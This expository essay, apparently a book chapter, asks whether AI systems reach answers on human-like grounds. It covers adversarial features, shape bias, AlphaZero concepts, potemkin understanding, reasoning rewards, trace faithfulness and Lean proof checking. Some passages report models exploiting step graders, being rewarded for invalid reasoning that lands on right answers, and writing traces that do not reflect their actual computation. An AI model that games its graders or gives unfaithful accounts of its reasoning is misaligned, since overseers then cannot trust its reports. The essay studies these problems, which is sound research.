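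To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training picture and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then trained a fresh network on the altered pictures with their new labels. To a person, these pictures looked clearly mislabelled, such as dogs labelled "cat". They chose the new labels at random in one version of the experiment, and in the other they gave every picture in a category the same new label, so that a network relying on the visible contents would consistently give wrong answers on normal pictures. They tested the fresh networks on normal, correctly labelled pictures from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a reduced version of ImageNet.

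| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each category moved to another | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. A network that had learned what people see in those training pictures would have got nearly every normal picture wrong. This network got 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so it must have learned something else that also occurs in normal pictures. The middle row is slightly weaker evidence, because a little visible information about the new labels may have leaked into the altered pictures.

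The result shows that patterns people don't recognise can also support correct answers about new pictures. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label and gives no special status to human concepts such as "tails" and "ears". Ilyas and colleagues infer that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people while the network relies on features they don't recognise.

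But the experiment doesn't show that projecting the patterns beyond the collection is justified. The test pictures came from the same source as the original training pictures, and the Covid detector's markers also did well on that kind of test. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two sorts of non-robust feature that would look equally strange. One sort responds to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but are tied to things people recognise, so it may be easier to interpret than it looks. The other responds to artefacts of the dataset that are unrelated to those things. A network that relied on the second sort would have the same fault as the Covid detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doesn't allow for the first sort and describes non-robust features as always "noise-like and meaningless to humans".

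Fragility is a separate complaint, and its seriousness depends on where people use the network. The altered panda is very close to the original in its pixels, but it would hardly ever occur unless someone computed it. On Vandenburgh's account of nearness, it may be a distant possibility for a zoologist sorting an archive, so the zoologist's belief that the picture shows a panda could be safe. A driverless car is more exposed, because vandals can put stickers on road signs. Buckner reports that researchers used such stickers to make a network read a stop sign as a yield sign.

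### Signal, noise and artefact

Buckner accepts that non-robust features are not merely noise, but he warns against concluding that they are signal, meaning real properties of the things in the picture, because they might be artefacts of processing. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about the position and brightness of the light source, but its shape comes partly from the lens, and nothing in the scene looks like it.

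Buckner writes that while he lived in Germany, he had visual migraines only when he cycled through a certain forest, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. The jagged, shimmering shape he saw was thus a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest. He also gives a mathematical example, the Gibbs phenomenon. If we approximate a signal by adding up waves, the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

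A pattern that people can't see may still be real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks uniformly dark to us may have striking contrasts for them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that such systems may succeed by detecting complex patterns that are spread along the whole protein chain and that people can't grasp. Biologists who rejected those patterns because they were unfamiliar might be rejecting real chemistry.

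He suggests three ways to tell the cases apart:

- **Tracing causes.** Engineers found that checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images came from the step size of one operation, and could then reduce them. Similar work might link other strange features to particular design choices.
- **Triangulation.** A feature that appears with many different learning methods is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.
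- **Intervention.** If changing a feature changes the thing under study, the feature is probably real. Medicine might have stopped Buckner's migraines, but it would not have altered the forest.

Non-robust features pass a weak form of triangulation, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool others with different designs. But the networks may share the design choice that produces the artefact, and Buckner notes that investigators won't know what to vary until they have traced some causes. He also allows that intervention is too strict as a general requirement. For example, a fever is a real sign of infection even though lowering it may not cure the patient.

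For prediction, the distinction matters less than it may seem. Someone who infers from a lens flare that there was a bright light outside the frame reasons well, as long as the pictures come from the same sort of lens. She would go wrong if she took the flare for an object in the scene, or applied the same rule to a camera that produces flares differently. So an artefact can be a good basis for a prediction even if it is useless as an account of the world. Whether it remains so depends on the processing staying the same, as well as on the world.

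### Texture and shape

Networks can also rely on different features from people, even when both can see the same ones. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and standard image networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. They reported that the networks tended to identify the object by its texture, whereas people tended to go by its shape. If the networks recognised aeroplanes by texture, they were not using the human concept of an aeroplane, even though they usually gave the same answers as people.

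*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found three flaws in that experiment. The "texture" included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage with networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

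Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They showed 20 people 800 photographs from 16 categories, each for a fifth of a second, and gave the networks the same photographs. They disrupted shape by cutting the pictures into squares and shuffling them, and reduced texture by smoothing the surfaces while keeping the edges. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained on pictures paired with text.

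| Change to the picture | People | Standard network | Same network, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled in 9 squares | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Shuffled in 36 squares | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture smoothed | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour removed | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The standard network suffered most when the small squares broke up local shape, such as the outlines of parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies on local shape and has no inherent bias towards texture. The evidence against a texture bias is weaker than it looks in the table, because the changes were not equally severe. By their own measures, smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling in 36 squares left about 18 per cent of the shape. A network that depended on texture could still have used the texture that remained after smoothing. The comparison between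 people and networks is more reliable, since both saw the same pictures. It shows that better training can bring a network much closer to human performance without changing its design.

A network does not always benefit from being closer to people. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same type of network on other kinds of image, the networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite images relied more on texture. Relying on texture seems right for satellite images, since a ploughed field has no characteristic outline and its surface distinguishes it from a housing estate. The team also cites earlier research in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted how well networks coped with new conditions. So the human preference for shape suits many everyday objects, but a predictor that lacks it may still have good grounds for its predictions.

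### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess allows a cleaner test of unfamiliar concepts, because the rules don't change and the result of a game doesn't depend on human judgement. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read accurately from its network. This supports those concepts, because two very different learners arrived at something similar.

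In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not have. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had considered. They took the simplest v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity at a step of the chosen line and z⁻ is its activity at the same step of an inferior line. Such a v describes something that the better plan has more of. They also searched for things that the better plan avoids.

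Most of these directions were useless, so the team filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, which could be reconstructed at least as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's.

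Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles illustrating three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without names or explanations for the concepts, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying and 47 per cent afterwards. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

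In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster called one of the ideas in another puzzle for the same concept "not natural".

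These numbers are small, with only about four puzzles per concept at each stage. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They checked for this sort of effect in the early version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less than training it on the concepts, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard given AlphaZero's strength.

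AlphaZero's plans were already good before the grandmasters saw them. That is a problem for the premise that only human concepts deserve to be projected, if "human" means "already in use among people". A defender of the premise could instead require only that people be able to learn the concepts. The study doesn't test this weaker requirement, because the team discarded concepts that another program could not learn, and four puzzles are too few to show that a grandmaster can't learn a concept. But it is hard to see why a winning plan would be worse if no person could master the idea behind it.

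Unfamiliar concepts are easier to check in chess than in medicine. Anyone who doubts one of AlphaZero's plans can play it out, but a hospital can't replay a patient's illness to check an unfamiliar sign. A human concept's long record therefore matters more in medicine as evidence that the concept will stay reliable.

### What it takes to have a human concept

A predictor that answers in human words has to use those words correctly, even if its grounds for the answer are unfamiliar to people. When a program labels two figures "the same", its user will draw the conclusions that follow from the ordinary meaning of those words. A few correct answers don't guarantee that the program's concept matches that meaning.

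Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, therefore propose testing whether a system understands a concept by varying the concept's instances. They used puzzles in which eight cells of a three-by-three grid contain figures and the solver chooses the contents of the ninth from eight options. Two networks trained on such puzzles scored 73 and 89 per cent on 10,000 standard test puzzles. They scored 49 and 62 per cent on 210 new puzzles that Odouard and Mitchell wrote about sameness, and 44 and 68 per cent on 80 new ones about progression. The better network recognised a progression in the number of sides of a figure, but not in the number of figures. A person who understood "one more each time" would probably manage both. Odouard and Mitchell believed that people would find the new puzzles easy but hadn't yet tested this, so some of the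 drop in scores may be because the new puzzles were harder.

Language models add a complication because they can also define their concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when a good definition is evidence of understanding. It represents an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible statement or example as valid or invalid, and calls the correct interpretation f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. A small set of questions can therefore be a "keystone", meaning that any human interpretation that gets them all right must be f*. A model might get them right with an interpretation that no person would have. The paper calls this potemkin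 understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to recognise, produce and edit examples of it. On average, the models failed 40 per cent of the time at producing examples and 40 per cent of the time at editing them. They were wrong on a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions that tested recognition, which is reported as a 55 per cent failure rate on a scale where guessing counts as 100. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

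The models also judged their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted its examples about 32 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had no single concept. DeepSeek-R1's did so only about 2 per cent of the time, yet it failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks. A model can evidently be consistent in its judgements and still not use a concept as people do.

Later models may well do better, so the rates matter less than the method. Its weak point is the assumption about people. Teachers know students who can recite a definition and then misapply it, and the team did not test people on the same tasks. Their examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make are persuasive for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where even the correct answers depended on experts' readings of Reddit posts. They also tried a stricter keystone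 that required several correct applications as well as the definition, but it improved the models' later performance only modestly.

No finite test can fully settle which concept a person or a model is using. Saul Kripke adapted Goodman's riddle to make this point about meaning. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has not shown which of the two she means. In practice we assume she means "plus", because other people extend the word as we do. We have less reason to assume this about a model, so its testers have to look for cases where a likely substitute for the concept would give a different answer. How far they need to look depends on what people will use the model for. If a model applies "slant rhyme" as poets do to every poem a student will ask about, its possible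 errors on other poems don't matter to her.

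## Right answers and invalid steps in language models

A language model can use every word of its answer correctly and still argue badly. Its reasoning trace can contain a false or unsupported step even when its final answer is correct. The usual way of training models to reason does not directly prevent this.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes several reasoning traces for each question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the traces with correct answers more probable. *VeriGate* (2026) calls this an outcome reward, a single score for the whole output. A process reward instead scores each step, given the question and the steps before it.

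If a model reasons validly in 60 per cent of its traces on a four-option question and guesses in the rest, it will be right 70 per cent of the time, and one in seven of the rewarded traces will be a lucky guess. Training will still favour the valid traces, because they are always rewarded and guesses are rewarded only a quarter of the time. But an outcome reward favours valid steps only as far as they produce more right answers, so it does not favour them over an invalid method that is right equally often.

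*ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that answered a multiple-choice question about two pairs of magnets. The model wrote that the first pair attracted each other, although the picture showed two south poles facing, but it still chose the right option. An outcome reward would have reinforced that trace. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) points out that a model can reach a right answer either through reasoning that is valid throughout or by making an error and then recovering from it.

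One remedy is to reward individual steps, which has had some success. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts an experiment with two grading models, one trained on people's marks for individual steps and the other trained only on whether final answers were right. When each chose among candidate solutions, the first chose a correct one more often. But a team that trained a large-scale model decided that step rewards were not worth the extra computation. Step graders are themselves trained models, so they can be biased, and the model they are grading can learn to exploit their mistakes. How much they help depends on how well they can recognise bad steps.

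### Grading flawed solutions

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with mathematics problems and their correct solutions. They introduced one of four flaws into each, leaving the final answer as it was:

- **Missing premise.** They deleted a fact from the problem, so the solution relied on information that the problem no longer gave.
- **Shuffled steps.** They put the steps in random order.
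- **Missing step.** They removed an essential step.
- **Circular reasoning.** A language model wrote a solution that asserted the right answer without deriving it.

Nine models, from DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1 to GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solved the original problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. Under the instructions, which included examples, only a solution without reasoning flaws deserved a 3, so the team counted any lower grade as noticing the flaw. The team also gave both tasks to 195 American adults.

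| Task | People | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Grading a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Grading bad reasoning with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Grading bad reasoning with a right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

In the last row, o1 scored lowest and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. People scored about six points lower at grading the flawed solutions than at solving problems, whereas even the best model scored at least 11 points lower. The direct comparison between people and models is less reliable because the people saw only school-level word problems, while the models also had harder competition problems, on which they graded less accurately.

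Models trained specifically to grade steps had similar difficulties. A developer who used them for process rewards could therefore still reward some of the same bad steps.

### How the right answer affects the verdict

Sun and colleagues think models are biased by answers they can easily work out. In their traces, the models often solved the problem first and then checked whether the given solution's answer matched theirs. Sometimes the models flagged something odd and invented a justification for it, but they seldom did this when the final answer was wrong. This evidence is suggestive, but another language model sorted the traces into these categories, and its labels matched people's on only 74 of 100.

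One of the examples is also debatable. In it, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the circular solution invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that he has 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave the solution full marks, crediting it with an equation it did not contain. But the solution does say that 20, when doubled for the cars, completes the set of 60. This checks the answer, though in inflated language, so the full marks had some basis.

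Sun and colleagues then examined the internal activity of four models. For one of them, they trained a simple classifier on solutions that the model had graded correctly, and it could tell sound from flawed reasoning with about 89 per cent accuracy. On flawed solutions that the model had wrongly accepted, the classifier's accuracy fell below 50 per cent. They take this to show that the right answer corrupts the model's internal record of validity. A simpler explanation is that the classifier may have learned to detect the model's coming verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning, because the two always agreed in the training cases.

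In a more direct experiment, they took flawed solutions that the models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer. This reversed between 50.5 and 87.3 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model. Replacing only the internal activity for the answer, without changing the text, had a similar effect. The answer clearly influenced the verdict, but some influence is appropriate because a wrong answer is itself a reason to reject a solution. A grader who had overlooked the flaw would also change her verdict when the answer became wrong.

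Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the solutions unchanged. They asked seven models to look for errors in physics solutions and gave them an answer presented as known to be correct. For 82 solutions with a wrong conclusion, they supplied either the true answer or the solution's own wrong one. When given the wrong one, the models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when given no answer.

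In 177 cases, a model identified the first error in a solution exactly without being given an answer. When given the true answer, it passed the solution in only 2 of these cases, but when given a wrong answer that matched the solution's, it passed 98. So these models overlooked errors they were able to find because the supplied answer agreed with the conclusion. When the supplied answer contradicted a sound solution, the models flagged errors 58 points more often, and in 165 of 199 newly flagged cases they placed the error in a middle step instead of the conclusion.

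Yeadon and colleagues point out that this can be rational, because a reliable answer is evidence about the argument that led to it. But a grader who depends on the answer can't independently check the steps. The answers are not always reliable either. The physics questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and the team judged the official answer wrong or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely.

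### Errors and omissions

The models in Sun and colleagues' study detected some of the four flaws more reliably than others. They detected most of the circular solutions, but many models had trouble with shuffled steps, and all did poorly with missing steps. People were close to chance on missing steps too.

An argument with a missing step may still be valid. Every written proof leaves something out, and if the omitted step is true and the reader can supply it, she still has good grounds for the conclusion. A teacher may deduct a mark because she wants evidence that the student knew the step, but someone who needs only the result has less reason to object. Shuffled steps are similar, since everything the argument needs is still on the page. The models did fail to follow their grading instructions, but this is weaker evidence that they accept bad arguments than failing to notice a missing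 premise would be, because no reader can recover a number that the problem never gave.

Yeadon and colleagues defined errors differently, counting a step as an error only if it made a false claim. A plausible claim without a proof did not count. They also studied mistakes that models made naturally. Three models from 2026 each answered 79 physics questions, which gave 237 traces. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer despite an error.

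Most of those 24 errors did not affect the argument for the answer. Eight were in reasoning that the model abandoned or corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to change the result. Only two traces had no valid argument for their right answer.

In one of these traces, the question was which property of a violin changes when a player fits a mute, and whether it goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of a vibration decreases, but the property in question was the vibration's frequency, which goes down because the mute adds mass. In the other trace, the model had to count how many of a system's eigenvalues were below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them were equal. The count was still right because the two values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both below 14. In each case the conclusion was true for a reason the model had not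 given, much like Smith's belief about the ten coins.

The low rate, two out of 154 right answers, suggests that strong models seldom reach a right answer by luck on questions like these. The team had chosen questions that needed an exact answer, to make lucky guesses less likely. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the people who marked the errors knew the right answers and may have read solutions with right answers less critically. The marking was also difficult. Physicists and a separate panel of language models agreed 79 per cent of the time on whether a trace contained an error, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

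### Steps that the text does not support

Lucky answers seem more common when models reason about a written passage. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected traces from ten models, most of them small, that answered questions about encyclopedia articles or arguments from standardised exams. A step counted as supported if its claim was stated in the passage or followed from it. Annotators marked each step of 437 traces, and 49.5 per cent of the traces with at least one unsupported step still ended in the right answer.

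This figure is the share of flawed traces that ended correctly, not the share of right answers that rest on bad steps. In the physics study, 24 of 107 flawed traces (22 per cent) ended correctly. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which automatic graders had disagreed, so their sample is not typical.

Their definition of an unsupported step is also broad, because it includes true facts that the model remembered from elsewhere. If the model relies on the fact that Lyon is in France and the passage doesn't mention it, the passage doesn't support that step, but the conclusion may still have good grounds. A reader would have reason to reject such a step if they had asked what a contract says, but not if they only wanted a true answer.

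Pham and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward by training three small models to answer such questions, first with a reward for the final answer alone and then with an additional reward for supported steps. The table shows the scores, from 0 to 100, that one of the two language models used as graders gave for how well the steps were supported.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
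|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

With the answer reward alone, all three models gave better answers, but two of them wrote steps that were less well supported. Adding the step reward improved both the answers and the steps. The improvement in the steps may be partly an artefact. The step grader was trained on labels from language models that included one of the two judges and a close relative of the other, so the models may have learned to write steps that these judges rate highly. The gains in final answers do not depend on the judges, so the step reward probably helped somewhat.

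### Valid conclusions as by-products

Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next word of ordinary text, and then to answer questions. A model that has had only the first kind of training is called a base model. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that when a base model draws a valid conclusion, the validity is a by-product of predicting plausible text.

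The study starts from two circuits that other researchers had found in base models. One completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by finding the names in the text and ruling out the one that is repeated. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it, so "Harry" leads to "Potter" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text.

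Suppose the prompt is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The first circuit selects "Sam", the only name not yet repeated, and the second adds "made dinner", which gives a valid conclusion. If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, the same two circuits produce "Ann had lunch". This doesn't follow, because Sam might have made dinner even if Ann hadn't had lunch.

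Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each form. Most of the models produced the predicted ending for most prompts of both forms. The researchers did not check whether the two circuits were responsible in these models, but their main point doesn't depend on it. A model that responds the same way whether or not the conclusion follows has the same fault as the network that would label any bird over water a gull.

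A defender of base models could reply that people often take "if" to mean "if and only if", which would make the second inference acceptable. The models may have picked up this habit from human writing. Chan and colleagues could accept that, since they claim that these models reproduce what people tend to write, valid or not.

Their more general argument is that training rewards a base model for predicting text, whether or not the text is correct. Good textbooks include wrong answers to explain common mistakes, so a model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting the text well. This shows that base models aren't trained only to give correct answers, but not that they are insensitive to validity, because a model that could recognise a mistake would be better at predicting the textbook's explanation of it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model has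 learned to recognise mistakes.

Chan and colleagues say that their findings cannot be assumed to hold for models with further training, including models rewarded for right answers. The reasoning models that Ozeki and colleagues tested nearly always followed formal logic when told to, which is some evidence that such models respond to logical form.

Part of the argument still applies to language models. If developers reward only final answers, training encourages valid steps only where the model needs them to get the answer right. It usually needs them on a hard physics problem, but it may be able to solve an easier one without relying on the steps it writes.

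### Whether the trace reports the computation

A trace can be a valid argument without describing how the model reached its answer. If Claude wrote out the school method for adding 36 and 59, every line would be valid, even though Claude adds these numbers differently, as described earlier. Conversely, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a trace may faithfully reflect the information the model relied on and still be incorrect.

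Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its trace. They cut the trace off after its first k words or word fragments, made the model answer at once, and calculated the probability that it gave its original answer. Their score takes a measure of the difference between this probability and the probability after the full trace, and averages it over every cut-off point. The score is close to zero if the model would have given the same answer from the start.

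They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzle-like tasks, rewarding only right answers. The score fell during training on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, which suggests the model had effectively settled on its answer before writing the trace. This score and a second measure, how clearly the trace led another model to an answer, both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended low, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well or better.

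Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a small number of good traces before reinforcement learning. The other was to include the two measures in the reward, which made the answers depend more on the traces without reducing accuracy. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, since an answer can depend heavily on a false step.

These results probably overstate the problem for harder work, because they come from small models on tasks the models could often do without writing anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research which found that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to succeed, and other work in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers to related questions. An explanation could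 help in this way and still leave out much of the computation. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of tests for faithfulness as of November 2026.

### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument, whether or not the steps describe how anyone found it. People and AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs as code in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each proof establishes its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that if a proof passes this check, people can know that it establishes the statement without reading the proof.

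A proof checker also shows whether an omission was harmless. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui describes his attempt to prove that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the sixty-page manuscript and suggested writing the argument in Lean. Most of it passed, but one step required a claim that the manuscript had skipped. Fukui had shown that certain expressions were not squares as formulas, but he needed to show that their values were never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number. Fukui had no proof of the stronger claim, so the omission was a real gap.

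The Riemann Hypothesis is a much larger example. It states that the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero only at certain well-understood points and at inputs whose real part is one half. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, in which he said he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

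Other people confirmed the proof within about a day without having to understand it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Independently written checkers also accepted the proof. This shows that the conclusion follows from those axioms. The proof would be no weaker if Claude had found some of the steps by luck, because the checkers would have rejected any invalid step.

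The checkers could not determine whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a separate condition. Experts had written and vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, before the proof existed. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

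An earlier version of the formal statement could have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis. The zeta function has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the definition in Lean gave it one there that nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, 1 would have counted as a zero where the hypothesis allows none. Lean would then have accepted a valid proof that the statement was false, since, as Fukui puts it, "A proof of the wrong statement is perfectly checkable." Mathematicians noticed the risk and showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement explicitly excludes 1.

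People can find further evidence that a formal statement is the right one. Sutherland used separately checked proofs to connect the result with known equivalents of the hypothesis, inequalities about whole numbers that do not involve the zeros of the zeta function. A mistake in the definition of the function would probably have broken that connection.

Fukui argues that a statement needs more scrutiny when its author also wrote the proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes such a case, in which language models wrote all the Lean code for a known theorem in quantum computing. The kernel could not check whether the formal theorem matched the published one, so the team and an author of the original result read the formal statement themselves, tracing every definition it used back to Lean's basic terms.

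## Supplying human concepts through labels, marked evidence and similarity judgements

A proof checker works because mathematicians have written down what counts as a valid step, but nobody has done the same for reading X-rays or recognising birds. For such tasks, developers can instead use training to supply part of what people know, by marking the parts of an input that should not matter, labelling the concepts an expert would use to reach an answer, or collecting people's judgements of which things are alike.

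### Penalising marked evidence

If a Covid detector relies on the letters at the edge of the film, the obvious correction is to mark the letters and train the detector not to respond to them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned this idea into a loss function. For each training image n, a person supplies a mask in which Aₙⱼ is 1 if pixel j should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

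L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term rewards right answers. In it, ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives category k for image n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The derivative in the second term measures how much the log probabilities would change if pixel j became slightly brighter, and multiplying it by Aₙⱼ restricts the penalty to marked pixels. The last term, a standard one, keeps the network's adjustable numbers, θ, small.

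The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the first two terms are about equally large. Accuracy on held-out images would be a poor way to choose λ₁, because those images contain the same shortcut.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner. In the training images, the digit y determined the square's shade, 255 − 25y, so every 7 had a square of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network was right on 99.6 per cent of the training images but only 55 per cent of the test images. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

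The penalty encourages a network to ignore the marked pixels but does not guarantee it. Training can leave some penalty in place if that improves the network's answers. Even a penalty of zero would show only that the network ignores slight changes to those pixels in the training images. For example, its answer could stay the same under small changes around shade 80 and around shade 180, yet be "7" at the first shade and "3" at the second. The accuracy on random shades shows that this did not happen here, but the loss function does not rule it out.

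Someone also has to know what to mark. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues propose training one network, marking whatever it was most sensitive to, and training another that has to learn a different rule. After a few rounds, an expert chooses among the results. On the digits, the second network recovered the normal accuracy without anyone pointing out the squares. But the expert still has to recognise the right rule when they see it. Ross and colleagues say a model is right for the right reasons only if its rules generalise well and conform to experts' knowledge, so a good rule that experts don't know would fail their definition.

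### Leaves and agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) made the marking interactive. Their system picks an image, predicts its label and highlights the regions that influenced the prediction. A person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the highlighted regions are irrelevant, she marks them as irrelevant. The system then trains again.

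The system can use her marks in a penalty like the one above, or it can make counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but with the marked part changed at random. In a test on pictures of clothing with misleading patches in the corners, adding one counterexample per image raised accuracy from 48 to 82 per cent.

Their main experiment used discs cut from the leaves of sugar beet plants, some healthy and some infected with a leaf-spot disease. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. The team trained a network on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, including some that people can't see. It reached 99 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected leaves), which the team found suspiciously good for such a difficult task. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Heatmaps showed that the network identified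 infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar reflected light differently under infected leaves.

A plant physiologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the team penalised the model's sensitivity to everything outside the leaf. The heatmaps then highlighted the leaf, and often the spots themselves. The team had no images without the telltale agar, so they replaced the background of the test images with a uniform average colour, computed in two ways.

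| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

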